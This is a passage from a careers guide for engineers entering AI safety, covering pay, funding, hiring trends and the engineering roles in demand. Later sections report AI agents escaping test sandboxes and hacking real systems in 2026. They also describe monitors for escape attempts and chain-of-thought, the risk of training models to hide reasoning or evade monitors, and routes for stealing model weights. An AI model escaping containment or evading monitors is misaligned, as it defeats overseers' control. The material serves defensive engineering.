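The average includes awards to senior people and early joiners, so a new recruit should not expect to receive that much. Early joiners got far better terms. Through 2023, Anthropic granted staff options to buy shares at an average of 52 cents, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and the company listed at $83.

Suppose Anthropic offers an engineer a salary of $372,500, the middle of its January safeguards range, plus $800,000 of stock vesting equally over four years. (The stock figure is invented, but NDTV Profit reports that most of the company's awards vest over four years.) If the share price doesn't move, she earns $572,500 a year. The middle of METR's range for a cloud infrastructure engineer is about $357,000, so she would give up about $215,000 a year there, all but $15,000 of it in stock. In the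 senior job at SecureBio, on $207,500, she would give up $365,000 a year, including $165,000 of salary. Someone with a mortgage would feel the loss of salary first, because she can't make payments with shares she hasn't received.

Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, told CNN that Anthropic employees understood what they would give up by leaving, so very few had left (reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*). If he is right, small organisations will struggle to recruit experienced engineers from Anthropic, which makes engineers from elsewhere more valuable to them.

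### Where the money comes from

A small nonprofit usually depends on grants, and a few funders supply much of the money. The sector as a whole isn't short of money. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, plus money from dozens of other donors. According to lukeprog, it is short of staff, because someone has to investigate each grant before it goes out.

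An organisation can therefore run short even when its main funder likes it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes works as a grantmaker, replied that he could name five groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why they were not fully funded. lukeprog would not discuss individual groups but gave general reasons. Some want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and other money is harder to find. Some could use more money well, but other uses of that money would do more good. Others have had a grant recently, or are waiting because no one has had time to review their renewal. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all of Alexander's examples had received Coefficient Giving money, most within the past year.

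Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that investigation has to be this slow. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, and thought one person ought to manage more than that. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong measure, since finding founders for new organisations takes much longer than renewing old grants. If the delay is real, it can threaten an engineer's salary whatever its cause.

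The usual measure of an organisation's financial safety is its runway, which is how long it could continue if no more money arrived. A hypothetical nonprofit with 20 staff, each costing $250,000 a year including overheads, spends $5 million a year, so $4 million in the bank would last a little under ten months. If it hired ten more people at the same cost, the money would last just over six months. An organisation can therefore look healthy because it is hiring, even as the hiring shortens its runway.

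Relying on a few donors also affects an organisation's independence. A co-founder of Coefficient Giving is married to Anthropic's president, and if Anthropic's staff give away as much stock as they have pledged, some evaluators may come to depend on donations from employees of a company they evaluate. Neither point shows that anyone has softened a report. An applicant who values independence could ask how the organisation would handle a finding that upset its largest donor.

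The danger at a nonprofit is that the organisation closes, while at a lab it is more likely that the safety work stops and the engineer keeps her salary. By Zvi's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it is unlikely to miss a payroll soon. But a lab can close a team while the company prospers, as OpenAI did with superalignment, and a safety engineer may then have to choose between a product job and leaving.

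### Changing direction, and knowing whether the work helps

FAR.AI warns applicants for its head of engineering job that it "will change a lot as an organization". This is partly deliberate, as it tries several lines of research, expands the promising ones and moves its teams between projects. METR is changing too. It describes its best-known test, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, as "close to saturation", meaning that the best models are nearing the limit of what the test can measure. METR is building a replacement and has begun to measure how models tend to behave and how easily people can monitor them.

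An engineer may therefore spend a year on a system that her employer then abandons. This is reasonable if the organisation drops projects because of evidence, but a bad sign if it drops them because a funder's interests have changed. Those interests can change quickly. Coefficient Giving, for example, recently closed one of its open calls for proposals so that its staff could spend more time starting new groups. That change also means more of the available jobs will be at organisations with no record to judge.

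It is even harder to tell whether a successful project lowers the risk. Small organisations tend to report papers, press coverage and famous collaborators, none of which shows that a model has become safer. FAR.AI sets itself a better standard in its *Research Lead* advertisement, judging its work by whether labs and governments change how they act. METR reports that the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all credit or endorse its work. This is some evidence of influence, though a company can credit METR without behaving any differently. METR also concedes that its evaluations are not yet fast or reliable enough to have a formal role in regulation.

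Engineers can at least measure the intermediate steps. Kaufman wants his team's system to process a batch of data in two hours instead of about twelve, and anyone can check whether it does. It is harder to tell whether the time saved would matter in a real outbreak, and that depends on people outside SecureBio acting on the warning.

### Questions to ask a small employer

A nonprofit with 20 staff can answer the following questions in an afternoon. The best time to ask them is after the nonprofit has shown serious interest in the candidate but before she resigns from her current job.

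- How many months could you operate without new grants, at the headcount you plan for next year? The current headcount gives a rosier answer. Ask as well what share of the budget comes from the largest funder and when that grant ends.

- Who would manage me, and how many other people does that person manage? If nobody there has run an engineering team, ask who would settle a technical disagreement. The engineer who joined most recently will know how much help new people really get, so ask to speak to her without the manager.

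- Which project did you stop most recently, and why? An organisation that explores several ideas should have an example ready. If it has never stopped anything, it may be lucky, or it may not be checking.

- What did a lab, a government or anyone else do differently because of your work? "They read our report" is a weak answer. A strong one names a decision and somebody outside the organisation who can confirm it.

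- What happens to my job if the answer turns out to be "nothing"? Good managers will have thought about this, and some will have a date by which they expect to know.

An engineer with a year's savings can accept worse answers about money than one who supports a family on a single income or whose visa depends on the job, but savings don't make up for poor answers about results.

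## Whether engineers without safety experience are hired directly

In 2022, 80,000 Hours called it a myth that software engineers need a machine-learning background to work on AI safety. In a review of software engineering careers, it advised people to apply directly to Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic if they could pass Andy Jones's test, which is to contribute to a major machine-learning library. 80,000 Hours thanked Jones for his help with the review, so its opinion and his are not independent.

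The advice is still good for experienced engineers, but it is now poor advice for people in a first or second job. Employers often overlook a lack of machine-learning or safety experience, but they have become reluctant to hire anyone who needs much teaching.

### What Anthropic's "about half" covers

Anthropic says about half its technical staff joined without machine-learning experience, which is still the best figure in favour of direct entry. The company advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews. Candidates write code live and may look things up, as long as they know the basic syntax.

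The figure covers everyone in technical work at Anthropic, whenever they joined. If it is up to date, the company's growth means that some of the half without machine-learning experience must have joined since the end of 2024. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the technical share of staff fell from 61 to 56 percent over a year. Applied to headcounts of 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, those percentages imply that the technical staff grew from about 570 to nearly 3,000.

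For half of the 3,000 employees to lack machine-learning experience, more than 900 of the 2,400 later recruits (38 percent) must have lacked it, even if all 570 early staff also lacked it and none of them left. The true share could be higher. The investor Paul Kedrosky, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), estimates that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months, which fits a workforce made up mostly of recent arrivals.

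The figure's weak point is that Anthropic doesn't say when it counted. A count from 2024 would not cover people who joined afterwards.

Even a current figure would not show an applicant's chances of being hired, because it leaves out everyone Anthropic rejected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 people without machine-learning experience and 2,000 people with it apply, and the company hires 200 from each group. Half the recruits would have no such experience, but the chance of being hired would be 1 percent for applicants without it and 10 percent for applicants with it.

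Anthropic also doesn't say how many of these people work on safety. The half without machine-learning experience would include an engineer who joined to build the billing system. About half the technical staff have PhDs. Anthropic doesn't say how far the two halves overlap, but a physicist who spent ten years writing simulations could well count as having no machine-learning experience. The company may be less likely to hire a web developer than someone with that background.

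### Experienced engineers from outside the field

The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot will accept a strong record from elsewhere in place of safety experience. They struggle most to find people who can lead work independently and who also care about AI risk.

The managers will do without safety experience because they expect so much engineering experience. The engineer in BlueDot's composite sketch makes good architectural decisions about complex systems, helps a junior colleague fix a tricky bug, and proposes a new process when the old one isn't working. If she is applying for a lead job, she has also built up an engineering team.

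BlueDot has a stake in this message because its article ends by promoting its free course, which it says AI safety organisations see as a strong signal of motivation. BlueDot also doesn't report how many of the managers had recently hired someone from outside the field. A manager who would accept an outsider in principle may still prefer a candidate who has already done the job at another nonprofit.

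Interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025 help explain why independence matters so much. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even if the organisation has money to hire more. Employers therefore pick people who can contribute at once with little help. Because they have little time to correct a hiring mistake, they also rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust who have worked with the candidate. According to MATS Research, employers consider these recommendations better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

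Experienced engineers from outside the safety field are at a disadvantage when employers rely on references. A payments engineer may have five former managers who would praise her, but a research lead at a safety nonprofit has probably never met any of them and can't tell how freely they give praise. Employers discount professors' references for the same reason, since professors routinely describe their students as brilliant.

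References probably matter less for engineers than MATS Research's account suggests. Its interviews were mostly about technical research, where employers most want people who can pick promising questions, an ability that can take months to assess. An employer can learn a lot about an engineer in an afternoon by reading her published code or watching her debug a system.

Labs tend to fill safety implementation roles from their own staff. MATS Research raised this as a problem for people coming out of fellowships, because the work takes senior engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry. Senior engineers from other companies already have those skills and lack only insiders' knowledge of the lab's systems, so the practice is a smaller obstacle for them. Anthropic's advertisements for safeguards roles were open to such engineers.

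An engineer without safety experience may face more competition from internal candidates than a year ago. According to Financial Express, Anthropic staff with at least a year's service were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. The company is also building a system to identify jobs that AI is about to disrupt, so it can move the people in them elsewhere. Some of those people will want the safety jobs that outsiders apply for.

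Applicants can learn little from being turned down. Some of the larger organisations MATS Research spoke to had enough work and managers for more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. Anthropic gives no feedback on résumés or interviews. An engineer who hears nothing after an interview could have failed the coding test, lost narrowly to an internal candidate, or applied in a month when the team had no approved vacancy.

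### Junior engineers

The most detailed evidence about junior applicants also comes from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's employment records, data on AI use, staff surveys, calendars, candidate assessments and 17 interviews. It reports that juniors fell from 27 percent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent by mid-2026. The junior share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. Junior job advertisements dropped especially sharply after December 2025, according to NDTV.

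Anthropic almost certainly employs more junior technical people than it did, even though their share has fallen, because the company has grown so fast. If the 21 percent applies to the technical staff of about 570 at the end of 2024, Anthropic had around 120 juniors then. If the 14 percent applies to the technical staff of nearly 3,000 in September 2026, it now has around 400. The dates of the percentages and staff counts don't match exactly, so these figures are approximate.

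New hires are the better guide for someone about to apply. Nine in ten of the technical people Anthropic now hires are above junior level, and the junior share of technical hires has fallen to a third of what it was. Anthropic would have had to triple its technical hiring to take on as many juniors as before. It reports that technical hiring grew and that the whole company tripled in size in a year, so the number of junior hires may have held roughly steady or fallen.

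#### Whether AI is the cause

Wilmers and colleagues link the fall to AI, and managers' own accounts support this. When the company surveyed its managers in April 2026, roughly one in three of those in machine learning reported that AI had led them to cut back on hiring, as did about one in five in software engineering. By then, engineering and research teams had given lower-level hiring less priority. Most managers also said AI had changed the skills they hired for, according to the study's text as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

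None of this can establish the cause, because nobody assigned AI agents to teams at random. The agents spread through the whole company while it tripled in size and hired sales, finance and recruiting staff even faster than engineers. The study's most careful comparison followed 192 engineers who took up coding agents and 74 who did not, but it measured how much code they produced, not whom the company hired. Even that result is uncertain because, as Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* points out, people with more ambitious projects had more reason to adopt the agents.

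Another possible explanation is that a company approaching one of the largest share listings in history can attract senior people who would have ignored it as a start-up. Hiring the most experienced applicants it could get would reduce the junior share even if AI had no effect.

The study's origins are also a reason for some caution. Two of its four named authors are economists at Anthropic, which published it about a month before its shares began trading. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that it was written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt*, 2026). His comments cast more doubt on the study's explanation than on its counts of junior hires, which are a simpler matter of record. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it benefits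 if investors believe that the agents can do a junior engineer's work.

Evidence from other employers suggests that AI is at least part of the cause. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) compares jobs that are highly exposed to AI with less exposed jobs in the same firm at the same time, so shocks to the whole firm, such as higher interest rates, cannot explain the difference. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 14 percent in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. The estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant.

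Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, doubts that ChatGPT started the decline. In a paper still under peer review, he finds that job markets exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He suggests that some employers were laying off people they had hired during the pandemic, and that some blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. If he is right, junior jobs may partly recover once those layoffs end, but if AI now does the work of junior staff, graduates who wait for the market to improve could wait a long time.

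#### Junior jobs at small organisations

Small organisations seem no easier for junior engineers to join than frontier labs. In 2022, 80,000 Hours thought that anyone who could build software could be useful at a small biosecurity organisation, even without much experience, but SecureBio's openings in June 2026 started at roughly Google's L4, one level above where new graduates usually start. METR has advertised an engineering internship, which Anthropic does not offer, but a single internship helps very few people.

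Good projects can substitute for years of service. BlueDot reports that a strong record can consist of "a few impressive projects", and Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumés. Suppose a 23-year-old has written a tool for testing models and two research groups now use it. She has shown that she can choose a problem, finish the work and respond when users report faults. An employer would still have to supervise her, but would take less risk in hiring her.

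A software project on its own now proves little about an applicant, because a coding agent can produce a respectable one over a weekend. It is harder to fake evidence that other people depend on the project and that the applicant has maintained it for a year.

#### The same study read by a senior engineer

The workforce study is mildly encouraging for someone with ten years in ordinary software work. It draws on thousands of assessments that Anthropic's staff wrote about job candidates. In those for technical jobs, autonomy and judgment have become more important, while domain expertise takes up a smaller share of the discussion. According to the study, as quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, managers increasingly look at "judgment and commitment" and less at specialised skills that AI tools have automated.

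Experienced engineers from outside the field lack domain expertise, and their most likely strength is judgment. They will also have to show that they use AI tools well. Managers mentioned candidates' record with such tools in about 5 percent of technical assessments in 2024, and in about three times that share by 2026. Engineers whose current employers restrict these tools may need to practise on their own projects.

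The assessments cover technical hiring in general, so safety teams may differ. For example, a team that studies deception in models could still want someone who has read the research. But nothing in the study suggests that a lack of specialised knowledge has become a bigger obstacle.

### Gaining experience before applying

If employers want people who need little help, a junior engineer might reasonably spend a few years in an ordinary software job first. A large company usually has many people who can review her code, whereas a safety nonprofit may have only one.

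Waiting could be better for the field as well. If she joins a nonprofit now, its best engineer might spend a day a week helping her during her first year, and she may not produce enough to make up for that lost time. If she learns the same things at a bank, the training takes up the bank's time instead of the nonprofit's.

However, this plan depends on a bank or technology company hiring her, and those jobs have become scarcer too. In *AI Is Taking Over Entry-Level Tech Jobs*, Shibu cites data from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn. New graduates made up 7 percent of hires at big technology companies in 2024, down by more than half since 2019. At start-ups, their share fell from 30 percent to under 6 percent over the same period. These figures predate the coding agents of 2026. The advice to get a few years' experience first is close to useless for someone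 who can't get a software job, though it is still good advice for those who have one.

An ordinary job may also teach less than it used to. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about how AI had changed their work. Some said they collaborated less with colleagues as they used AI more. If engineers elsewhere also ask a model their questions, juniors will have fewer chances to watch an experienced person reason through a problem.

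Requirements may rise in the meantime, since the organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to put more weight on judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. An engineer who spends three years getting faster at writing code could end up meeting 2026 requirements that employers no longer care about. Those years will count for more if she spends them designing systems, deciding what to build and taking responsibility when something fails.

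An engineer's choice also depends on when she expects the greatest danger. If she thinks the most important decisions about AI will come within three years, she has a strong reason to look for useful work now, even if she would do it better later. She has time to build her skills first if she expects the problem to last for decades.

#### Applying first

Most people who already have a job can apply while they prepare. Anthropic lets rejected candidates apply again after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills have changed materially.

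Suppose an engineer has a 5 percent chance of getting an offer today and would have a 15 percent chance after a year of study in her spare time. If she applies both now and in a year, instead of only in a year, her chance of at least one offer rises from 15 to about 19 percent, since she fails only if both applications fail (0.95 × 0.85 is about 0.81). She might also start a year earlier. This assumes that the first rejection doesn't count against her and that preparing for interviews takes little time away from her studies. Both seem plausible at a large lab. At an organisation of 15 people, the same person may read both applications, so a careless first attempt could hurt her chances more.

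How long to prepare depends on what is missing, and the gaps differ enormously in size.

| What the engineer lacks | Rough time to make it up | Whether to apply in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI risk | About 30 hours, the length of BlueDot's course | No, because it is quick to fix and managers will ask about it |
| Machine learning | A few months of full-time study for someone who knows the mathematics, by Jones's estimate of 2021 | Yes for security, infrastructure and safeguards; seldom for research |
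| A reference from someone in the field | About three months, the length of a typical fellowship project | Yes |
| Several years of engineering | Several years | Yes, if she has substantial projects of her own to show |

A lack of background in AI safety is the gap that people worry about most, and it is the quickest to close. An engineer who reads in the evenings for a month or two can learn enough to explain why the work matters, though a course won't make her an expert. She may also find that the arguments don't persuade her.

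A reference is harder to plan for. Fellowships give newcomers a supervisor who can vouch for them, although some employers told MATS Research that three months was often too short to tell whether someone who does well under close supervision can also work independently. An experienced engineer may not need a fellowship. If she fixes bugs in an evaluation group's open-source software for a few months, the group's staff will have seen how she works.

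Machine learning is the skill gap most likely to make an engineer consider quitting her job to study. Quitting makes sense if she wants a research job, has savings and already knows she enjoys the work. In 2022, 80,000 Hours pointed engineers to two funds that might pay for this study. A security engineer who wants to protect model weights could apply now, and six months of machine-learning courses would mostly delay her application.

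## Which engineering skills the employers want

Frontier labs advertise most often for information security, the protection of computers and data from intruders, at least among the jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks could do a lot of good. The nonprofit lists such jobs on a public board, which carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. It tags each posting with one or more of the skills that matter most. Across all employers on the board, research was the most common tag, on 43 percent of postings, while software engineering was on 21 percent and information security on 19 percent.

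### Three years of job postings

Six companies that train large models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) posted 645 of the jobs. Of these, 314 had the information security tag and 253 had the software engineering tag. Since 129 had both, 438 jobs (68 percent) had at least one of the two tags. Only 37 percent had the research tag. Anthropic posted about two in five of these 645 jobs, but its mix of tags was close to that of the whole group.

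Many of the labs' engineering jobs don't seem to need a research background. Of the 253 software engineering postings, 142 (56 percent) did not have the research tag. Some of those may still have required machine learning, since the board has no separate tag for it.

| Employer | Postings | With the software engineering tag | Share of those that also had the research tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six labs | 645 | 253 (39%) | 44% |
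| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 71 (33%) | 63% |
| Other public bodies | 171 | 20 (12%) | 75% |
| All employers on the board | 3,654 | 758 (21%) | 48% |

The UK AI Security Institute wants engineers nearly as often as the labs do, but it usually wants them to do research as well. In three years it posted 26 engineering jobs that weren't also tagged as research, while the labs posted 142. Other public bodies seldom look for engineers.

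Nonprofits posted 440 jobs, most often tagged research (47 percent), policy (30 percent) and outreach (21 percent). Software engineering was not among the top three tags, so at most 21 percent of the postings had it. Ten percent had both the engineering and research tags, so at least about half of the nonprofits' engineering jobs also called for research skills. An engineer who wants to work at a nonprofit and has never run an experiment should probably learn how.

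Security specialists have a stronger reason to consider labs. The six labs posted 18 percent of all the jobs on the board but 46 percent of those tagged information security.

The numbers have several weaknesses. 80,000 Hours picks jobs that it thinks could have a high impact, so the board leaves out most of the labs' product work, and the 68 percent doesn't describe their hiring as a whole. Many jobs never reach the board, particularly those that small organisations fill through people they know. Some postings appear twice, and others cover several vacancies. More than half of all the postings came from employers that weren't labs, public bodies, universities or nonprofits, and many of these were small companies. The totals cover three years in which the work changed a lot, and they don't include how many people applied for each job.

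The tags can also understate demand for data engineers. Only 83 postings (2.3 percent) carried the "data" tag, but the tags cover only a job's main skills, and employers often treat data engineering as part of software engineering. For example, Anthropic wanted experience of building and maintaining data pipelines for a Safeguards Evals job titled "Software Engineer". Data engineers can find such jobs by searching under that title and reading the duties.

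### Full-stack engineering

Full-stack engineers build the screens people use and the servers and databases behind them. At an AI lab, the users are often colleagues. In its Research Tools advertisement, Anthropic wanted someone with at least five years' experience who could join a research team, learn its subject quickly and find out what was slowing it down. Sample projects included software that helps researchers see how a model behaves and where it fails, and a safe place to run AI-written code.

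The people who review possible misuse also need software. The job in Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards Foundations (Internal Tooling)* (2026) is to maintain the programs reviewers use to open a case, label it, investigate it and decide what to do about the account. An engineer who has built an internal tool for a bank's fraud team has already done very similar work.

Most of a full-stack engineer's skills transfer. She already knows how to watch people work, build a prototype in a few days and improve it when they complain. The web technologies are also the same. Anthropic named React, TypeScript and Python, which are all common in ordinary companies.

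An engineer will have to learn what makes an experimental result believable. Suppose she builds a dashboard that compares two models, and one completes 31 of 50 tasks and the other 34. A bar chart would make the second model look better, but if both models really succeed about 65 percent of the time, a gap of three tasks or more would appear by chance in roughly three comparisons out of five. A good dashboard shows this uncertainty and lets the researcher open the individual attempts, because a recorded failure is sometimes caused by a bug in the scoring program.

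Poorly designed review software can also affect safety. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Each task comes in a training environment, which also contains the tools and the scoring program. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing flags in response. A full-stack engineer could help by building review software that requires a reason before a flag is dismissed, or that shows reviewers how often similar flags have proved correct.

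### Data engineering

Data engineers build the systems that collect, store and process large amounts of information. In AI safety, much of that information is a record of what models did. A model working on a long task may produce thousands of lines of reasoning, run hundreds of commands and exchange messages with other programs. Data engineers have to store all of this so that researchers can search it.

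One of Anthropic's main safety goals is to have such records, held centrally, for all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. OpenAI is expanding a similar system, whose monitors check a model's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by its own agents during a test, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity is detected. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. False alarms can therefore disrupt legitimate work, as they can with a filter on a deployed model.

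An engineer who has processed card payments or advertising clicks will know most of the techniques. She has dealt with records that arrive late or twice, and with renamed columns that break other people's reports. WeAreDevelopers reposted an Anthropic advertisement for this type of engineer to build and run storage and measurement systems for the safeguards teams. Biosecurity groups need similar skills for their sequencing data.

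Experiments need more careful records than most businesses keep. Suppose a model deceives its testers in 4 percent of attempts in March, and in 9 percent when researchers repeat the test in June. The model may have become more deceptive, but someone may also have changed the instructions, the scoring program or the time limit. They can tell which only if the record of each attempt includes the exact version of everything involved.

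Data engineers new to the field also have to learn which information must never reach a model in training. If the questions from a safety test get into the training data, the model may pass because it has seen the answers. Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, making the company's monitors much less useful. Anthropic traced the mistake to several wrong settings and, in the process, found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. Experienced data engineers have cleaned up similar systems, but they have seldom worked on one where a wrong setting could make a model harder to supervise.

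Some data jobs are close to research. In Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards Labs* (2026), an engineer makes researchers' prototypes reliable enough to run on real requests and builds the data and evaluation systems around them. Anthropic listed five years' experience and a background in fraud detection or in running machine-learning systems as advantages. An engineer who wants to move towards research could learn a lot in such a job, because she would see which ideas fail in real use.

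### Infrastructure engineering

Infrastructure engineers maintain the computers that everyone else's software runs on. At a lab, these include clusters, which are large groups of machines that work together on one job. In Anthropic's *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards* role, the engineer builds the systems that the company's safety tools run on, which requires knowledge of both machine learning and distributed systems.

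Infrastructure engineers also build sandboxes, isolated environments where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed a vacancy for a "Software Engineer, Sandboxing".

#### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the three incidents that Anthropic reported at the end of July, a mistake in an outside tester's setup had left its models connected to the internet, so they didn't need to break out, although the testers had told Claude that it had no access.

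Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. As an invented example, if a sandbox fails once in every 10,000 attempts, a lab that runs 100,000 attempts should expect about ten escapes. If a separate firewall fails equally often, and independently of the sandbox, both will fail together only once in 100 million attempts. That independence is hard to achieve. If the sandbox and the firewall both depend on the same service, a flaw in that service could defeat them together.

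Much of the work that followed aimed to make the layers independent. OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share less with the real machine than ordinary containers do. Two separate sets of network controls surround them, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing shared services that could let code bypass those controls, and building a tool that can stop a whole class of tests at once.

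Anthropic built a monitor that spots attempts to escape from a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check their network settings before every evaluation and to keep cyber tests offline unless a test needs the internet. Before a test begins, it wants them to have the model look for ways to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection. Both companies paused some of their testing or training while they made these changes.

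*When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a November 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, argues that infrastructure engineers cannot rely on instructions to a model to make up for weak infrastructure. It was written by a manager at Forescout, and the argument suits a company that sells security products, but Anthropic's incidents support it. Clear instructions are still useful as an extra layer of protection. Anthropic recommends wording them as rules ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the setup, which may be false.

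#### What an infrastructure engineer already knows

Engineers who have worked at cloud companies on isolating one customer's code from another's could be useful to a sandboxing team almost immediately. They know how to restrict network traffic, run software across many machines and diagnose outages when on call.

Anthropic evidently thought that product engineers could contribute to its defences within weeks. In April 2026, before the July incidents, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen those defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. An outsider would probably take longer, because these engineers already knew Anthropic's systems and had specialists to guide them.

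Engineers would have to get used to software that may try to escape its restrictions. An ordinary program retries a blocked connection and then stops, while a capable agent may try something else, and a lab may run the same test thousands of times. Engineers also have to avoid training models to evade their monitors. If a monitor lowers a model's score whenever it catches an escape attempt, training may strengthen the attempts it misses. Anthropic had to modify its monitor for this reason before using it in reinforcement learning. An infrastructure engineer doesn't need to know how to design a training method, but should know enough to ask a researcher how a new alarm will affect training.

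### Security engineering and model weights

Protecting the model weights is the security engineering task at a lab most closely tied to catastrophic risk. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explains why in a report based partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at AI companies. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and expertise. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. A thief with the weights could skip nearly all of that and run the model for an estimated half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief could also use the model without restrictions or monitoring, bypassing every safeguard on the company's own service.

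#### Who might steal the weights, and how

The possible thieves of model weights range from criminals looking for easy money, through skilled hackers and disgruntled employees, to states with large intelligence agencies, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of the RAND report that Irregular's chief executive co-wrote. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most dangerous attackers as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels and is intended to withstand such an operation. Thiergart and colleagues add that a model that tried to copy itself out of the company would be another kind of insider threat.

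RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine groups. The table combines some of the groups and gives examples of defences an engineer might build.

| Broad route to the weights | Examples of defences |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised software on the company's machines | Prompt security updates, and a rule that only tested and digitally signed code runs near the weights |
| Using stolen logins or flaws in the login system | Fewer accounts with permanent access, and services that check each other's identity |
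| Avoiding the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy | An inventory of every copy, and automatic checks for wrong settings |
| Tampering with software or equipment from suppliers | Checks on outside code, and a protected process for building the company's own |
| Gaining physical access or intercepting data | Encrypted storage and connections, and chips that resist tampering |
| Bribing, threatening or planting an employee | Approval by two people for critical operations, and monitoring of unusual access |

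An attacker needs only one of these routes to work, so a company that defends one very well may still lose its weights through another. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders were a serious danger. They disagreed more about what the best-equipped states could do, partly because many of those states' attacks never become public.

#### Limiting how fast data can leave

Frontier models are large, so a thief who gets past every other defence still needs time to copy the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes. If engineers limit the connection to one megabyte a second, it would take about 23 days, which is long enough that someone would probably notice.

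The limit on outgoing data also has to leave room for the model's answers. One megabyte a second is enough for about 250,000 tokens a second, at roughly four characters each. A popular service that produced ten million tokens a second would need 40 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use that whole connection could copy the weights in 14 hours. Engineers therefore have to combine the limit with checks on what is leaving. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices, which could make it impractical to train a model across several sites.

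RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and describes a data center that would run trained models while protecting them from the most capable states. The design uses one-way data links and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that parts of the system behave as intended. Few software engineers have worked on anything like this, so hardware engineers and people who know formal verification may be in demand.

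#### Everyday security and its limits

Most of Anthropic's security work is less exotic than building isolated networks. The company describes security as getting "a large number of small things right", and it wants to have completed most of a long list of improvements by July 2027. Engineers who like finishing dull but important jobs would probably do well there. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two, but by October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

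*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the research ideas that let a company train a better model with less computing power. These ideas are harder to protect than model weights because a researcher can give one away in conversation, which limits on network traffic can't prevent. The best defence is to restrict how many people know the whole of an idea, but this also makes it harder for researchers to work together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably reach the first three of their five levels of protection on their own, but might need help from governments to reach the top two. A security engineer can build the systems that control access to documents, but she will also have to persuade researchers to accept them.

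#### What a security engineer already knows

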